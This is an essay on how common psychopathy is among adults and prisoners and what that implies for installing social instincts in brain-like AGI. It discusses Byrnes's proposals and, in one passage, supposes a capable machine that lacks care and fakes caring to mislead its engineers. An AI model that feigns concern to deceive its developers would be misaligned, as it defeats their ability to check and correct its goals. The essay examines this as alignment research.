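# How common psychopathy is, and what that says about installing caring in minds

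## Why would the number of psychopaths matter to someone building an AI?

Psychopathy is a personality pattern of callousness, lack of guilt, manipulation and, in most measures, impulsive antisocial conduct. About one adult in a hundred meets strict criteria, and the share among prisoners is many times higher. Courts and clinicians have long cared about these numbers because psychopathy helps predict reoffending. Hemphill and colleagues reviewed nine studies in 1998 and found that psychopathic offenders were about three times as likely as other offenders to reoffend within a year of release.

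Some people who work on AI safety are interested in the number of psychopaths for a different reason. Most humans grow up with at least some concern for other people. If engineers ever try to give a machine the same concern by copying whatever produces it in us, the only evidence we have of how reliably that process works comes from humans.

Suppose a man persuades an elderly neighbour to lend him her savings. He can tell that she is lonely, he notices when she starts to worry, and he knows what to say to calm her down. After he has spent the money, he can describe quite accurately how frightened she must be and explain why most people would call what he did wrong. He understands her fear about as well as anyone would, but none of this bothers him or gives him a reason to stop.

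The man lacks prosocial motivation, which means wanting other people to fare well for its own sake, and not only as a means to something else. The last part matters because he may be perfectly pleasant to his neighbour for as long as it benefits him.

### How clinicians measure psychopathy

The standard instrument for assessing psychopathy is the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), which the psychologist Robert Hare and his colleagues developed. A trained assessor interviews the person, reads records of their history, and rates twenty items at 0, 1 or 2 points each. The usual cut-off for calling someone a psychopath is 30 out of 40.

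The items fall into two groups. Factor 1 covers interpersonal and emotional traits such as glib charm, grandiosity, lying, shallow emotion and lack of guilt or empathy. Factor 2 covers impulsive and antisocial traits such as irresponsibility, early delinquency, living off other people and having no long-term goals. Nobody can reach the cut-off of 30 on Factor 1 items alone, so the man with his neighbour's savings might well score below it if he has otherwise led an orderly life.

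Psychopathy is measured on a continuous scale, and the cutoff for calling someone a psychopath is a convention. Grann and colleagues used a cutoff of 25 in a 1999 study of Swedish forensic patients. The claim that one percent of adults are psychopaths means that one percent reach a chosen cutoff on a particular test, and the percentage changes if the cutoff does.

People who cite the percentage in arguments about AI are using it as a base rate, which is the frequency of an outcome in a reference group, used as a starting estimate for a new case. Someone who knows only that a stranger is an adult should start with around a 1% chance that the stranger is a psychopath. If the stranger is in an American prison, the starting estimate should be 15 to 25%, going by Hare's figures from 1996. The method works as long as the new case resembles the members of the group in the ways that affect the outcome.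 The main difficulty in applying it to a machine that nobody has built yet is knowing whether the machine will resemble people in those ways.

### Copying human social instincts into a machine

Steven Byrnes, whom Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes as a physicist turned AI safety researcher, has written at length about how one might do the copying in a brain-like AGI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is an AI that can do the whole range of things people do, such as founding a company or working out a new scientific theory. A brain-like AGI is a hypothetical one whose learning and motivation would work on principles similar to those of the human brain, unlike today's language models, which begin by learning to imitate human text.

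Byrnes (2026), in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, divides the brain into two parts. More than nine tenths of it, including the cortex, starts life producing nothing useful and learns from experience. The rest, chiefly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains the species' inborn reactions and, among other jobs, sends reward signals to the part that learns. A squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts and a human's rewards gaining status, so the two animals end up wanting quite different things even though their learning systems are fairly similar. Neuroscientists have not settled whether the brain divides this cleanly.

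AI researchers use the term "reward function" for the part of a learning system that scores outcomes as good or bad. The same program can become good at chess or at Go, depending on which game it is rewarded for winning. In humans the counterpart is the set of innate drives, including hunger, pain, curiosity and what Byrnes calls social instincts. These are drives such as sympathy and the wish for approval, and he thinks prosocial motivation grows from them. A social instinct is much cruder than the adult idea of altruism. The brainstem supplies whatever first makes helping a friend feel good, and people learn the rest, including what charities and debts are, over a lifetime.

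On this view, a machine needs some drives to become intelligent, probably including curiosity, at least early in training. Byrnes thinks humans' social instincts, like disgust and the fear of spiders, are not necessary for general intelligence. Developers in a hurry would therefore leave the social instincts out, and they would have little choice, since nobody yet knows how the circuits behind them work.

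In *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 12. Two paths forward*, Byrnes proposes two routes to a safe machine. One is to reverse-engineer the human social instincts, remove those we would rather not pass on (he mentions rage and lust for power), and install the rest. He calls the result a "social-instinct AGI". It would also need suitable experience to learn from, but experience would not be enough without the instincts. Byrnes points out that when people have raised wolves and chimpanzees in loving human families, it has often ended badly. His later *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* covers implementation details for moving such drives into source code.

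The other route, which Byrnes calls "controlled AGI", is to decide what the machine should be trying to do and build it to do that. Anyone taking this route would have to check the machine's goals. With a social-instinct AGI, he writes, our confidence would come from knowing the process that produced the goals, because it would be roughly the process that leads humans to behave altruistically, at least sometimes. So the track record of that process, which includes psychopaths, matters a good deal.

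### The argument from one percent

People tend to make the resulting argument in passing. Written out, it has five steps:

1. About 1% of adults lack working prosocial motivation.
2. Natural selection had millions of years in which to install it.
3. So the process that installs prosocial motivation in humans fails at least one time in a hundred.
4. Engineers who try to copy that process will have far less time, and will understand it poorly.
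5. So they should expect to fail at least one time in a hundred too.

The argument is a strong challenge to anyone who thinks that caring comes automatically with intelligence or a decent upbringing, who must then explain why some people with these advantages lack it. Byrnes, who made the proposal, would also accept that engineers will understand the process poorly. He doubts that the reverse-engineering will be complete, and thinks a more realistic hope may be to understand the 20% of the circuitry that accounts for 80% of human social behaviour.

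The inference doesn't justify the words "at least", because 1% could be too low or too high as a count of failures. The strict cut-off of 30 lowers the count by leaving out people such as a cold, law-abiding person who scores 22. But points for impulsive and criminal behaviour may raise it by pushing someone who does feel for other people above 30. We can't tell which error is larger until we know how many people on each side of the cut-off lack concern for others.

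The step about natural selection assumes that selection favored caring in everyone. Harris and Rice, reviewing attempts to treat psychopathy for the *Handbook of Psychopathy*, instead regard psychopaths as people following a viable evolutionary strategy of lying, cheating and manipulating, with nothing "wrong" that a therapist could fix. If they are right, selection produced or at least allowed the 1%, so the figure does not measure how hard caring is to install.

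The comparison with engineers leaves out their advantages. They can deliberately aim at a target, test a design, and discard it if they dislike the result, which natural selection could not do. Someone might reply that engineers should not rely too heavily on these advantages, because a clever machine could fake caring. But the advantages do mean that having less time than evolution is a poor guide to the odds by itself.

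If one adult in a hundred meets the criteria for psychopathy, the other ninety-nine do not, and most of them seem to care about somebody. They grew from genomes that nobody designed, through childhoods of very uneven quality. A process that works this well without supervision looks like a good one to copy, so someone building an AI has reason to learn how it works before looking for a replacement.

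The same caveat applies to the optimist's argument as to the pessimist's, though. Someone who scores below 30 on the PCL-R may still lack a conscience, so if strict criteria miss some failures, the share of successes is below 99%. How good 99% is also depends on the use. A human society can absorb a few uncaring members, partly because each is only one person with ordinary human powers. It is far from obvious that the same would hold for very capable machines.

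In a more ambitious version of the optimistic reading, the human figure shows that minds in general tend not to be ruthless. Byrnes's *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026) is a conversation with a fictional optimist who argues this way. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human.) The optimist says that approximately 100% of the minds we have ever met, human or AI, are not ruthless sociopaths, so it would be strange to expect the next one to be one.

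Byrnes argues that evolution "did go out of its way" to make humans non-ruthless, by giving us social instincts. This seems right, at least about what the human figure can be evidence for. Ninety-nine percent is how often things turn out acceptably when the instincts are installed. It is very little evidence about a machine whose designers never installed them, which Byrnes expects to be ruthless by default. On his view, the human rate, good or bad, could only be relevant if someone seriously tried to copy those instincts into a machine.

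### Whether such minds exist, and how often they arise

People conflate two claims in these discussions. The existence claim is that a mind can be highly capable and still not care about anyone. The frequency claim is about how often a process meant to produce caring minds produces an uncaring one.

Byrnes mainly uses psychopathy to support an existence claim, which a single clear case is enough to establish. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, to show that general intelligence does not require human social instincts, he points to "high-functioning sociopaths", roughly what clinicians would call intelligent psychopaths who stay out of trouble. They understand science and language, and they can carry out elaborate plans. They can answer quiz questions about honour and justice correctly, but they have no motivation to act on the answers. He says an AI that could do everything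 such a person can do would plainly count as AGI.

Byrnes backs this up with an argument about where moral motivation comes from. Suppose somebody tells you that you ought to put pebbles in your ears. You ask why, and they say that your ears have no pebbles in them but really should. However long you keep asking, their answers won't move you unless one appeals to something you already find motivating. Byrnes thinks that in most people, ethical arguments appeal to social instincts. More intelligence won't make those arguments motivating to someone who has no such instincts.

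His own evidence about sociopaths is thin, and comes mostly from having known a couple of them well. He also grants that they have some social instincts, since they would rather manipulate people than toys. So the example supports the claim that a capable mind can have social drives very different from the usual ones, but it doesn't show that a capable human mind can have none at all.

The clinical research supports the same conclusion and is considerably stronger evidence. Hare found little correlation between IQ and either total PCL-R scores or the emotional traits of Factor 1. Only the antisocial traits of Factor 2 were linked to lower intelligence, and the link was modest. If coldness damaged general ability, people with higher Factor 1 scores should have had lower IQs.

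Psychopaths also don't seem to be bad at reading people. In a 2004 study that included 59 male prison inmates, Book and colleagues found that inmates with higher PCL-R scores made no more mistakes than the others in naming the emotion on a face. In a companion study, they filmed inmates trying to imitate emotional expressions, and the high scorers' fearful faces showed more intense fear. The samples were small, but the results are some evidence against the theory that the man in the example simply doesn't notice what his neighbour feels.

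The question of what psychopaths imply about the fragility of human values came up fairly early in AI safety, in work for the Singularity Institute, one of the field's first organisations. If healthy people, often with a normal upbringing, can turn out amoral, how likely is an AI to be nice to us by default?

Part of the interest was in whether anyone can persuade a psychopath to care, and the results are discouraging. Rice, Harris and Cormier followed up offenders from an intensive therapeutic programme in a maximum-security hospital, on average ten and a half years after treatment. Compared with similar men who had mostly gone to prison, the treated non-psychopaths committed less new violence and the treated psychopaths committed more. The researchers speculated that both groups had learned social skills and how to take other people's perspective. If so, the psychopaths used what they learned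 differently. The study illustrates the difference between teaching a mind about feelings and getting it to care about them, though one unusual programme cannot show that no treatment works.

All of this would still hold if the true prevalence of psychopathy were 0.1% or 4%. Byrnes makes the same point about intelligence with a patient known as SM, who has no amygdala (a deep brain structure important for fear) and more or less lacks negative social emotions, but still has general intelligence. One patient is enough to show that this combination is possible, even though a single case can't be used to estimate how common it is.

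The frequency claim needs much more support: a test that picks out the absence of caring, a sample that represents the population, and some reason to think that the process in question is the one we want to forecast. Writing on "psychopathic AI" has quoted a prevalence of 1 to 4% in the general population, a fourfold range. It has mostly focused on how a psychopath's mind differs, so that engineers can avoid building the same thing, and has relied heavily on two experiments.

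Drayton and colleagues (2018) tested 106 male offenders from a high-security prison. Each man looked at a picture of a figure in a room with dots on the walls, and reported how many dots either he or the figure could see. Most people answer more slowly when the figure sees a different number of dots, even when reporting their own view, because they work out the figure's perspective without meaning to. This effect was weaker in men with higher PCL-R scores. When asked to report the figure's view, however, high scorers were no more hindered by their own view than the other men were. They seem to have taken the figure's perspective less automatically, though they could do it when asked.

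The other experiment, by Blair and colleagues (2004), was a learning game. On each of 80 trials, players saw one of eight numbers and chose whether to press a key. Pressing for four of the numbers won between 1 and 2,000 points, and pressing for the other four lost as much. Psychopathic players learned about the winning numbers as well as the comparison group did, but they kept pressing for the losing numbers more often than that group. They did not learn any faster when the losses were bigger.

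People have concluded from these results that engineers should build machines that cannot switch off their model of how an action affects others, and that learn from punishment as well as reward. That may be sensible, but the advice is about mechanisms and doesn't depend on how common psychopathy is. It does depend on treating the differences as deficits. Perhaps psychopathic players are able to learn normally but find losing points less unpleasant. An engineer copying human instincts would then have to get the strength of those instincts right, as well as the mechanisms behind them.

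Neither Byrnes nor the earlier writing on psychopathy and AI uses the human rate to make a numerical forecast, such as a 1% or 4% chance that a social-instinct AGI would not care. Byrnes's reason for not trying is that such a machine would almost certainly fall far outside the human range in at least some respects, so we could not assume that what holds for people holds for it.

A forecaster who still wanted to apply the human rate to AI would also have to decide what counts as one attempt at instilling caring. In humans, each child counts as one attempt. The count is less clear for AI, because a laboratory might discard forty bad prototypes before releasing anything, or it might release the first one that seemed friendly and copy it a million times.

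## How common is psychopathy in the general population?

Very few researchers have tried to count psychopaths among ordinary adults. The PCL-R is slow to administer and relies on records that most adults don't have. If 1% of adults are psychopaths, a thousand assessments would find only about ten. So the 1% figure circulated for about a decade before anyone tested it on a representative sample, and the samples since then have been small.

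### Where the one percent came from

In March 2018 Michael McCaul, a congressman from Texas, told a television interviewer that 1 in 100 people are sociopaths. *Michael McCaul says 1 in 100 people is a sociopath* (Selby, 2018), a PolitiFact fact-check, traced the number. McCaul's staff had found it in a 2012 article in the FBI's *Law Enforcement Bulletin*, which gave it as a share of men. That article cited a 1998 book chapter in which Robert Hare wrote that psychopaths made up "perhaps 1% of the general population".

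When Selby then asked Hare about the number, Hare replied that he had offered it many years earlier as an informed guess, and that later studies had borne it out. He also restated it more narrowly, saying that around 1% of men would score 30 on the PCL-R, or 18 on its screening version, the PCL:SV. The screening version has 12 items and a maximum of 24 points, and an assessor can score it without consulting records. If women are half as likely as men to reach the cut-off, 1% of men means only 0.75% of adults.

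A second estimate, based on the prevalence of antisocial personality disorder, gives roughly the same number. This disorder is a psychiatric diagnosis for people who persistently violate the rights of others. *Notes on Psychopathy*, a collection of excerpts compiled for the Singularity Institute, quotes the estimate from a 2005 book by Blair and colleagues. Up to 80% of American prisoners meet the criteria for antisocial personality disorder, while 15 to 25% meet the PCL-R criteria for psychopathy. Blair and colleagues inferred that about a quarter of people with the disorder are psychopaths. According to the American psychiatric manual of the time, about 3% of the community had the disorder. A quarter of that is 0.75%, which Blair and colleagues gave as an estimate for men.

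The multiplication is sound, but the inputs are uncertain. Dividing 15 and 25 by 80 gives 19 to 31%, while *Psychopathy is a neglected public health problem* (Chinchilla, Reidy and Kosson, 2026) uses one third. The current edition of the psychiatric manual puts the prevalence of the disorder at 0.2 to 3.3%. Multiplying the lowest inputs gives 0.04%, and multiplying the highest gives 1.1%.

The ratio also comes from prisons, where people with antisocial personality disorder are probably more severe cases than those with the same diagnosis who have stayed out of prison. If so, a quarter is too high for the general population. Leaving out psychopaths who don't have the disorder would lower the estimate, though Chinchilla and colleagues describe them as a small minority. And since the prison rates came from Hare, the result is not really an independent check on Hare's guess.

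Data on children gave Blair and colleagues some support. On a rating scale of psychopathic tendencies, between 1.23% and 3.46% of children in community samples scored above the cut-off the group used in its research. That was again about a quarter of the number with conduct disorder, the childhood counterpart of the adult diagnosis. The matching fractions are mildly reassuring, but the children's cut-off is a convention too.

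### The British household survey

In *Prevalence and correlates of psychopathic traits in the household population* (2009), Coid, Yang and colleagues, including Hare, used the PCL:SV to assess 638 people aged 16 to 74 in households in England, Wales and Scotland. They describe the study as the first survey of psychopathy to use a standard instrument on a representative sample of the general population.

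The survey had two phases. In such surveys, researchers ask a large sample screening questions, give a smaller sample the full assessment, and then weight the results to represent the population. The weighted prevalence was 0.6%, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.2 to 1.6%, so the data are compatible with anything from one adult in 500 to about one in 60.

The interval is wide because so few people scored high. In a simple random sample of 638, a rate of 0.6% would be about four people, and missing two of them would halve the estimate.

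People who cite the survey in support of the 1% figure often overlook its cut-off. Coid and colleagues counted everyone who scored 13 or more, just over half of the available points. Researchers usually call a score of 13 to 17 "subclinical" and reserve the word psychopathy for 18 and above, the cut-off in Hare's restated claim. So the survey found fewer people than he had guessed even with a broader definition, and the rate at his cut-off can only be lower.

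Several things could have lowered the British figure. A household survey misses people in prisons, hostels and psychiatric wards, where psychopathy is much more common. Someone with no interest in other people's projects may also be more likely to refuse an interview or lie in it, and without records the assessor has little to check the answers against. Nobody knows how large these effects are.

### Why a meta-analysis found 4.5 percent

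The largest number in serious circulation comes from Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues (2021), in *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population*. They searched for every published study that had assessed adults outside prisons and clinics and reported how many were psychopaths. They found 15 studies with 16 separate samples, totalling 11,497 people, and the pooled prevalence was 4.5%. They then split the studies in several ways:

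| Group | Pooled prevalence | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All 16 samples | 4.5% | 1.6 to 7.9% |
| PCL-R or PCL:SV | 1.2% | 0 to 3.7% |
| Other instruments | 5.4% | 1.9 to 9.5% |
| Community samples | 1.9% | 0 to 5.0% |
| University students | 8.1% | 5.7 to 10.6% |
| Staff of organisations | 12.9% | 3.2 to 24.7% |
| Men | 7.9% | 1.6 to 15.8% |
| Women | 2.9% | 0.5 to 5.9% |

Prevalence in the individual samples ranged from 0 to 21%. I², roughly the share of the variation between studies that chance cannot explain, was 97.4%. The studies evidently did not measure the same thing in the same sort of people, so the average depends heavily on which studies were included.

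Students supplied seven of the 16 samples in this pool and about 4,700 of the 11,497 people, or 41%, which is far more than their share of any country's adults. Community samples supplied about 6,100 people, and samples from organisations supplied the remaining 668. The community figure of 1.9% is therefore a better estimate for adults in general than the overall 4.5%.

A third of the community participants behind the 1.9% estimate came from one Swedish town, where a psychiatrist diagnosed them in 1972 using a clinical interview of unknown reliability. That study put psychopathy at about 6%, ten times the British rate.

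It is hard to say why students score so high. Sanz-García and colleagues suggest that the choice of degree matters, since business students have scored higher than psychology students on one questionnaire. Age may also contribute, because psychopathy tends to decline over the life span. But researchers assessed all the student samples with questionnaires, never with Hare's interview-based checklists. In an analysis that included both sample type and instrument type, sample type still predicted prevalence, while instrument type narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055). With only 16 data points and so much overlap between the two factors, I would not expect any statistical method to separate their effects.

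The 1.2% for Hare's checklists is close to his guess but does little to confirm it, because two of the four samples did not represent the general population. One consisted of 203 American managers and executives, mostly men, whose rate differs from the general population's. Another consisted of 224 Canadian men who remained after the researchers excluded everyone with antisocial or borderline personality disorder. The other two were the British survey and a sample of 514 American adults.

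A later paper, *Prevalence of psychopathy in a community sample of Spanish adults* (Sanz-García, Peña Fernández and colleagues, 2022), excludes the managers and averages the three community samples at the usual cut-offs of 30 and 18, which gives 0.27%. The rates were about 0.1% in Britain, 0.2% in the United States and 0.9% among the Canadian men, or about four people out of 1,376 in total. If those were four cases in a single random sample, the 95% interval would run from about 0.1% to 0.7%. The exclusions from the Canadian sample probably bias the average downward, and the absence of women from that sample probably biases it upward.

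### How questionnaires produce extra psychopaths

Many of the high rates follow from how researchers drew the line. Questionnaire scores often come as T-scores, a scale on which the average person gets 50 and the standard deviation is 10. Fritzon and colleagues, who studied 261 purchasing and supply professionals in Australia in 2017, counted anyone at 65 or above as a psychopath. In a normal distribution 6.7% of people are at least that far above the average. As Sanz-García and colleagues point out, the rule guarantees a rate of about that size before anyone has filled in a form. (Fritzon and colleagues found 21%.)

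Three other studies in the meta-analysis set the cutoff above 70, which by the same reasoning yields about 2.3%. The figure would be about the same even if everyone in the population had very few psychopathic traits, as long as their scores varied and the norms came from that population. Other researchers used software to sort respondents into clusters and labelled the highest-scoring cluster psychopathic. The people in that cluster may well be unusual, but its size is little help in estimating how many of them would reach 30 on the PCL-R.

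Even a questionnaire with a sensible cut-off will overcount a rare condition. Suppose that 1% of adults are psychopaths by the PCL-R standard, and that a questionnaire correctly flags 80% of them and wrongly flags 3.7% of everyone else. Among 10,000 adults, it would flag 80 of the 100 psychopaths and 366 of the other 9,900 people. Fewer than one in five of those 446 people would be psychopaths, and the measured prevalence would be about 4.5% instead of 1%.

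The error is so large because non-psychopaths outnumber psychopaths by 99 to 1, so the small percentage of them misclassified as psychopaths far outnumbers the psychopaths correctly identified. Missing a fifth of the real cases has little effect by comparison.

To run the calculation backwards, write *p* for the true prevalence, *s* for the share of real cases that the test catches (its sensitivity) and *f* for the share of other people that it wrongly flags (its false-positive rate). The reported rate *r* is then

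*r* = *s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*)

and solving for the true prevalence gives

*p* = (*r* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

With a reported rate of 4.5%, a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 3.7%, the formula returns 1.05%, which is the original 1% apart from rounding. It is very sensitive to the false-positive rate, though. Keeping the reported rate at 4.5% and the sensitivity at 80%:

| False-positive rate | Implied true prevalence |
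|---|---|
| 0% | 5.6% |
| 1% | 4.4% |
| 2% | 3.2% |
| 3% | 1.9% |
| 3.7% | 1.05% |
| 4.5% | 0% |

The 80% and 3.7% are illustrative values, chosen to show how 4.5% on questionnaires and 1% on the PCL-R could both be accurate for the same population. Confirming this explanation would require giving the questionnaires and the PCL-R to the same large community sample. Each questionnaire would need a separate comparison, because the 4.5% is an average over many different tests and rules.

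The same arithmetic applies to Hare's checklists. If assessors in the British survey had wrongly scored just 0.5% of ordinary people at 13 or above, most of the reported 0.6% would have been mistakes. If they had made no such mistakes but missed half the real cases, the true rate would have been 1.2%. When a condition is this rare, a survey needs a very accurate test to estimate its rate precisely.

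A more basic problem is that the term "false positive" suits a disease that a person either has or lacks. The psychologist Scott Lilienfeld told Selby that the 1% figure, though defensible, is misleading because it implies that 1 in 100 people differ from everyone else in kind and not just in degree. Most of the 366 people in the example would not be warm-hearted, and many would presumably be rather callous people who would score 15 or 20 on the PCL-R. The correction converts a questionnaire rate into a PCL-R rate, and someone who thinks a score of 20 is already bad enough has less reason to apply it.

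### The Spanish study

In the 2022 paper, Sanz-García and colleagues tried not to rely on any one theory of psychopathy. They used the answers of 682 Spanish adults, aged 18 to 84, to a 240-item general personality questionnaire, which scores people on 30 traits such as altruism, modesty and self-discipline. They translated six definitions of psychopathy into lists of these traits, including a list of 12 meant to match the PCL-R.

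A trait counted as present if the person was at least one standard deviation from the average in the psychopathic direction. Someone with about three quarters of the traits on a list counted as a clinical case, by analogy with the cutoff of 30 points out of 40, and someone with about 60% counted as subclinical. For most lists, a person also needed traits from each main component of psychopathy, so nobody could qualify on impulsiveness alone. The definition from the American psychiatric manual used a different rule.

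Clinical rates ranged from 0 to 1.0% across the six definitions and averaged 0.55%. Subclinical rates ranged from 0.3 to 4.2% and averaged 1.65%. The definition modelled on the PCL-R gave 0.4%, or three people. The researchers also applied the psychiatric manual's definition to another Spanish dataset of 1,052 people and found no cases.

The low rates partly reflect the method used, as did the high rates in the studies the group criticises. About 16% of people are at least one standard deviation from the mean in a given direction on any one trait. If the 12 traits were unrelated, only about one adult in 100,000 would have nine of them. The actual rate was several hundred times higher, so the traits cluster in the same people. But how many people qualify still depends on how many traits they must have.

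The analogy with the PCL-R may also be too strict, because a person can reach 30 on the PCL-R with ten items at 2 points and ten at 1, and so with only half the traits in full. Psychology students also recruited the convenience sample from their own relatives and friends between 2002 and 2004. Still, the study gives some evidence that psychopathy is rare under several rival definitions if they require most of its features at once.

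### Men and women

In the meta-analysis, men were more than twice as likely as women to count as psychopaths (7.9% versus 2.9%). Both numbers are high because the comparison used only six studies, several of which tested students with questionnaires. The ratio is more informative than the percentages themselves, and men also have the higher rate among prisoners.

The Spanish study found no difference between men and women. On the definition modelled on the PCL-R, 1.0% of men and 2.6% of women were clinical or subclinical cases, and on the other definitions the rates for the two sexes were close. Coid and colleagues did not find a significant difference in Britain either, but their survey had only a handful of cases, so it would usually fail to detect a difference even if men were twice as likely as women to be psychopaths. The Swedish psychiatrist, who diagnosed many more people, put the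 rate at 8.2% for men and 3.1% for women.

Recent writers tend to assume a difference of about this size. *Sex as a moderator in the associations between psychopathy facets and aggressiveness*, a 2025 article, quotes 1 to 2% for men and 0.3 to 0.7% for women, which would be 0.65 to 1.35% of all adults. Men are probably at least twice as likely as women to reach the strict cut-off, but most of the evidence comes from prisons and from studies that use looser definitions.

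### Recent figures and other countries

The figures in recent articles mostly repeat earlier work. *Is it good to be bad?*, an evolutionary review from 2022, quotes 1 to 3% of the population. The top of that range is well above the rate in any of the three community samples at the usual cut-offs. Chinchilla and colleagues (January 2026) rely on a British figure of 0.7% from Coid and Yang.

Coid and Yang also found that this 0.7% accounted for 17.5% of violent incidents over five years, 25 times their share of the population. This suggests the checklist picks out a real group rather than random errors. The test is not completely independent, though, because the checklist gives points for antisocial behaviour, and many people who get those points are bound to be violent.

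All the samples in the meta-analysis came from the United States, Canada, Britain, Australia, Sweden, Belgium and Portugal. Sanz-García and colleagues found no effect of country, but they could only compare these Western countries with one another. In 2012, Neumann and colleagues studied 33,016 people from 58 countries and found that average levels of psychopathic traits differed between world regions. They measured four groups of traits on a short questionnaire but did not define which combination would make someone a psychopath, so their data do not show how common psychopathy is.

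A worldwide rate would matter to anyone who treats psychopathy as a failure of human biology. A similar rate everywhere would suggest that culture has little to do with it, while large differences would mean that some societies do better than others with much the same innate drives. The Western samples can't settle this. Researchers who surveyed more countries would still have to show that the checklist, which Hare developed with North American prisoners, measures the same thing in each of them.

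### A defensible range

A reasonable estimate is that about 0.2 to 1.2% of adults in ordinary Western households would score at least 30 on the PCL-R, or 18 on the PCL:SV. The low end is slightly below the average of the three community samples, and the high end is the pooled figure for Hare's checklists, which includes managers. One percent is towards the upper end of this range. With the lower cut-offs, the British, American and Spanish samples suggest a rate between 0.6 and about 2%. Rates of 4.5% and above come from counting people who score high on questionnaires, many of whom would not qualify as psychopaths if assessed with the PCL-R.

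For the strict standard, the household evidence fits "up to about one person in a hundred fails to meet it" better than the "at least one in a hundred" that the pessimist in the argument about AI wanted to claim. The figure would be much higher only under a looser definition, or if a large number of psychopaths lived outside ordinary households.

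## Why is psychopathy far more common in prison, and which figure is the base rate?

Household surveys miss prisoners, but counting them would not change the national rate of psychopathy much, because so few adults are in prison. If 0.5% of adults are prisoners and 20% of those are psychopaths, they add 0.1 percentage points. People often quote the prison rate beside the population rate as though both measured how often humans turn out to be psychopaths.

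### Rates in different prisons

Estimates of the share of prisoners who are psychopaths vary enormously. Coid, Yang and colleagues (2009), in *Psychopathy among prisoners in England and Wales*, cite rates from 3% to 73% in different countries. These are some of the better-documented ones:

| Group | Cut-off | Share at or above it |
|---|---|---|
| Men in Canadian prisons, 1991 | 30 | 25% |
| Men in North American prisons, 2003 | 30 | 15.7% |
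| Women in North American prisons, 2003 | 30 | 10.3% |
| Female offenders, 13 studies | 30 (or 18 on the PCL:SV) | 11.9% |
| Homicide offenders, meta-analysis | 30 | 27.8% |
| Men in prisons in England and Wales, 1997 | 30 | 7.7% |
| Women in prisons in England and Wales, 1997 | 30 | 1.9% |

All but the last two rows come from Sanz-García and colleagues, who wanted figures to compare with their results for the general population. They think the best ranges are 15 to 25% for male offenders and 10 to 12% for female offenders, though some averages for men are as high as 35%.

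People most often repeat the 25% in the first row, which is the rate among 1,200 men in Robert Hare's 1991 manual for the PCL-R. In the second edition, published in 2003, the rate was 15.7% among 5,408 men. *Psychopathy and dangerousness*, by Gillespie, Jones and Garofalo, still gives 25% for prisoners and cites the 2003 edition for it.

In 2007 Guay and colleagues reanalyzed the 2003 sample, dropped 543 men with missing items, and reported that 19% of the remaining 4,865 were psychopaths. That is about 924 men, compared with about 849 in the full sample. Removing men cannot raise the count, so the two analyses must have handled the scores differently. A gap of three percentage points on nearly the same data suggests that the decimals in these estimates are not reliable.

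Many of the older samples consist of whichever prisoners a research team could reach, mostly men in medium- or high-security prisons. Coid and colleagues wanted a rate for an entire prison system, so they used a 1997 survey that covered all 131 prisons in England and Wales. Interviewers questioned 3,142 prisoners. Clinicians then tried to interview a random fifth of them, and the final sample had PCL-R scores for 391 men and 105 women.

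About thirty of the men and two of the women scored 30 or more. The 95% confidence interval is 5.2 to 10.9% for men and 0.2 to 6.9% for women. The true rate for men was probably a little under 7.7%, because the survey deliberately sampled a larger fraction of men awaiting trial (9.4% of whom were psychopaths) than of sentenced men (6.2%). Weighting the two groups by their numbers in prison gives about 6.9%.

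### Why North American rates are higher

The English rate for men is about half of Hare's 2003 rate, and the gap for women is much larger. One likely reason is that the studies sampled different kinds of prisons. In England and Wales, the average PCL-R score was 6 in open prisons, which have the lowest security, and nearly 15 in the group that included the most secure prisons. A study of only secure prisons would therefore have overestimated the rate of psychopathy across the country's prisons.

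This probably isn't the whole explanation. In a meta-analysis of homicide offenders, Fox and DeLisi found higher psychopathy scores in the United States and Canada than in Finland, Sweden and Germany, even though all the offenders had committed the same kind of crime. The United States also imprisons a much larger share of its adults than England does. All else being equal, this should make American prisoners more like the general public, and so lower the rate of psychopathy among them.

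Some researchers have blamed the test. Cooke and Michie argued in 1999 that a Scottish prisoner needs a higher level of the underlying trait than a North American one before an assessor can detect some of the items. They recommended a cut-off of 25 for Scotland. Cooke and other colleagues later revised this to 28, and in 2007 Bolt, Hare and Neumann, using a related statistical method, concluded that the correction should be only about half a point. The disagreement is about which items to treat as working identically in both places, since those items are the baseline for comparing the rest.

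The rate depends heavily on the cut-off score. In *Social preferences and psychopathy in a sample of male prisoners*, a 2024 pilot study of 35 men, one man scored at least 30 and four more scored between 25 and 29. The rate was therefore 3% by the American cut-off of 30 and 14% by the cut-off of 25 that the researchers describe as European. An American rate and a European one are comparable only if both use the same cut-off.

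Even "Europe" may be too broad a category. When Cooke surveyed sentenced men in Scotland, about half as many scored 30 or higher as in England and Wales. He and Michie suggested that Scottish psychopaths tend to move away. Coid and colleagues tested this hypothesis in English prisons and found only partial support. Inmates born in Scotland had longer and more varied criminal records than inmates born in England, but they had not started offending earlier or scored higher on the personality disorders that go with psychopathy.

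Societies may also differ in how much they encourage or suppress psychopathic traits. If so, there should be a similar gap between ordinary North Americans and ordinary Europeans, but Sanz-García and colleagues found none in their few samples. On present evidence, the difference between prison systems reflects whom researchers tested, and how, more than how many psychopaths each continent produces.

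### Prison as a filter

A prison population consists of people who broke the law, got caught, and received a sentence that hasn't ended. Each of those steps is more likely for someone impulsive and indifferent to other people, so psychopaths accumulate. Some round numbers show how strong the effect is. Take 100,000 adults, of whom 1% are psychopaths and 0.5% are in prison, and suppose that 20% of the prisoners are psychopaths:

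| | In prison | Free | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychopaths | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Everyone else | 400 | 98,600 | 99,000 |
| Total | 500 | 99,500 | 100,000 |

So 10% of psychopaths are in prison, about 25 times the rate for everyone else (0.4%). Even so, 90% of psychopaths are free, and most prisoners are not psychopaths.

The ratio does not depend on how many people the country imprisons. If *p* is the share of all adults who are psychopaths and *q* is the share of prisoners who are, then a psychopath is

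*q*(1 − *p*) / *p*(1 − *q*)

times as likely as anyone else to be in prison. The result does depend heavily on the two rates. With the English figure of 7.7% for *q*, the ratio falls from 25 to 8. If instead *q* stays at 20% and only 0.3% of free adults are psychopaths, which is close to the average of the three community samples, the ratio rises to about 62 and a quarter of all psychopaths are in prison.

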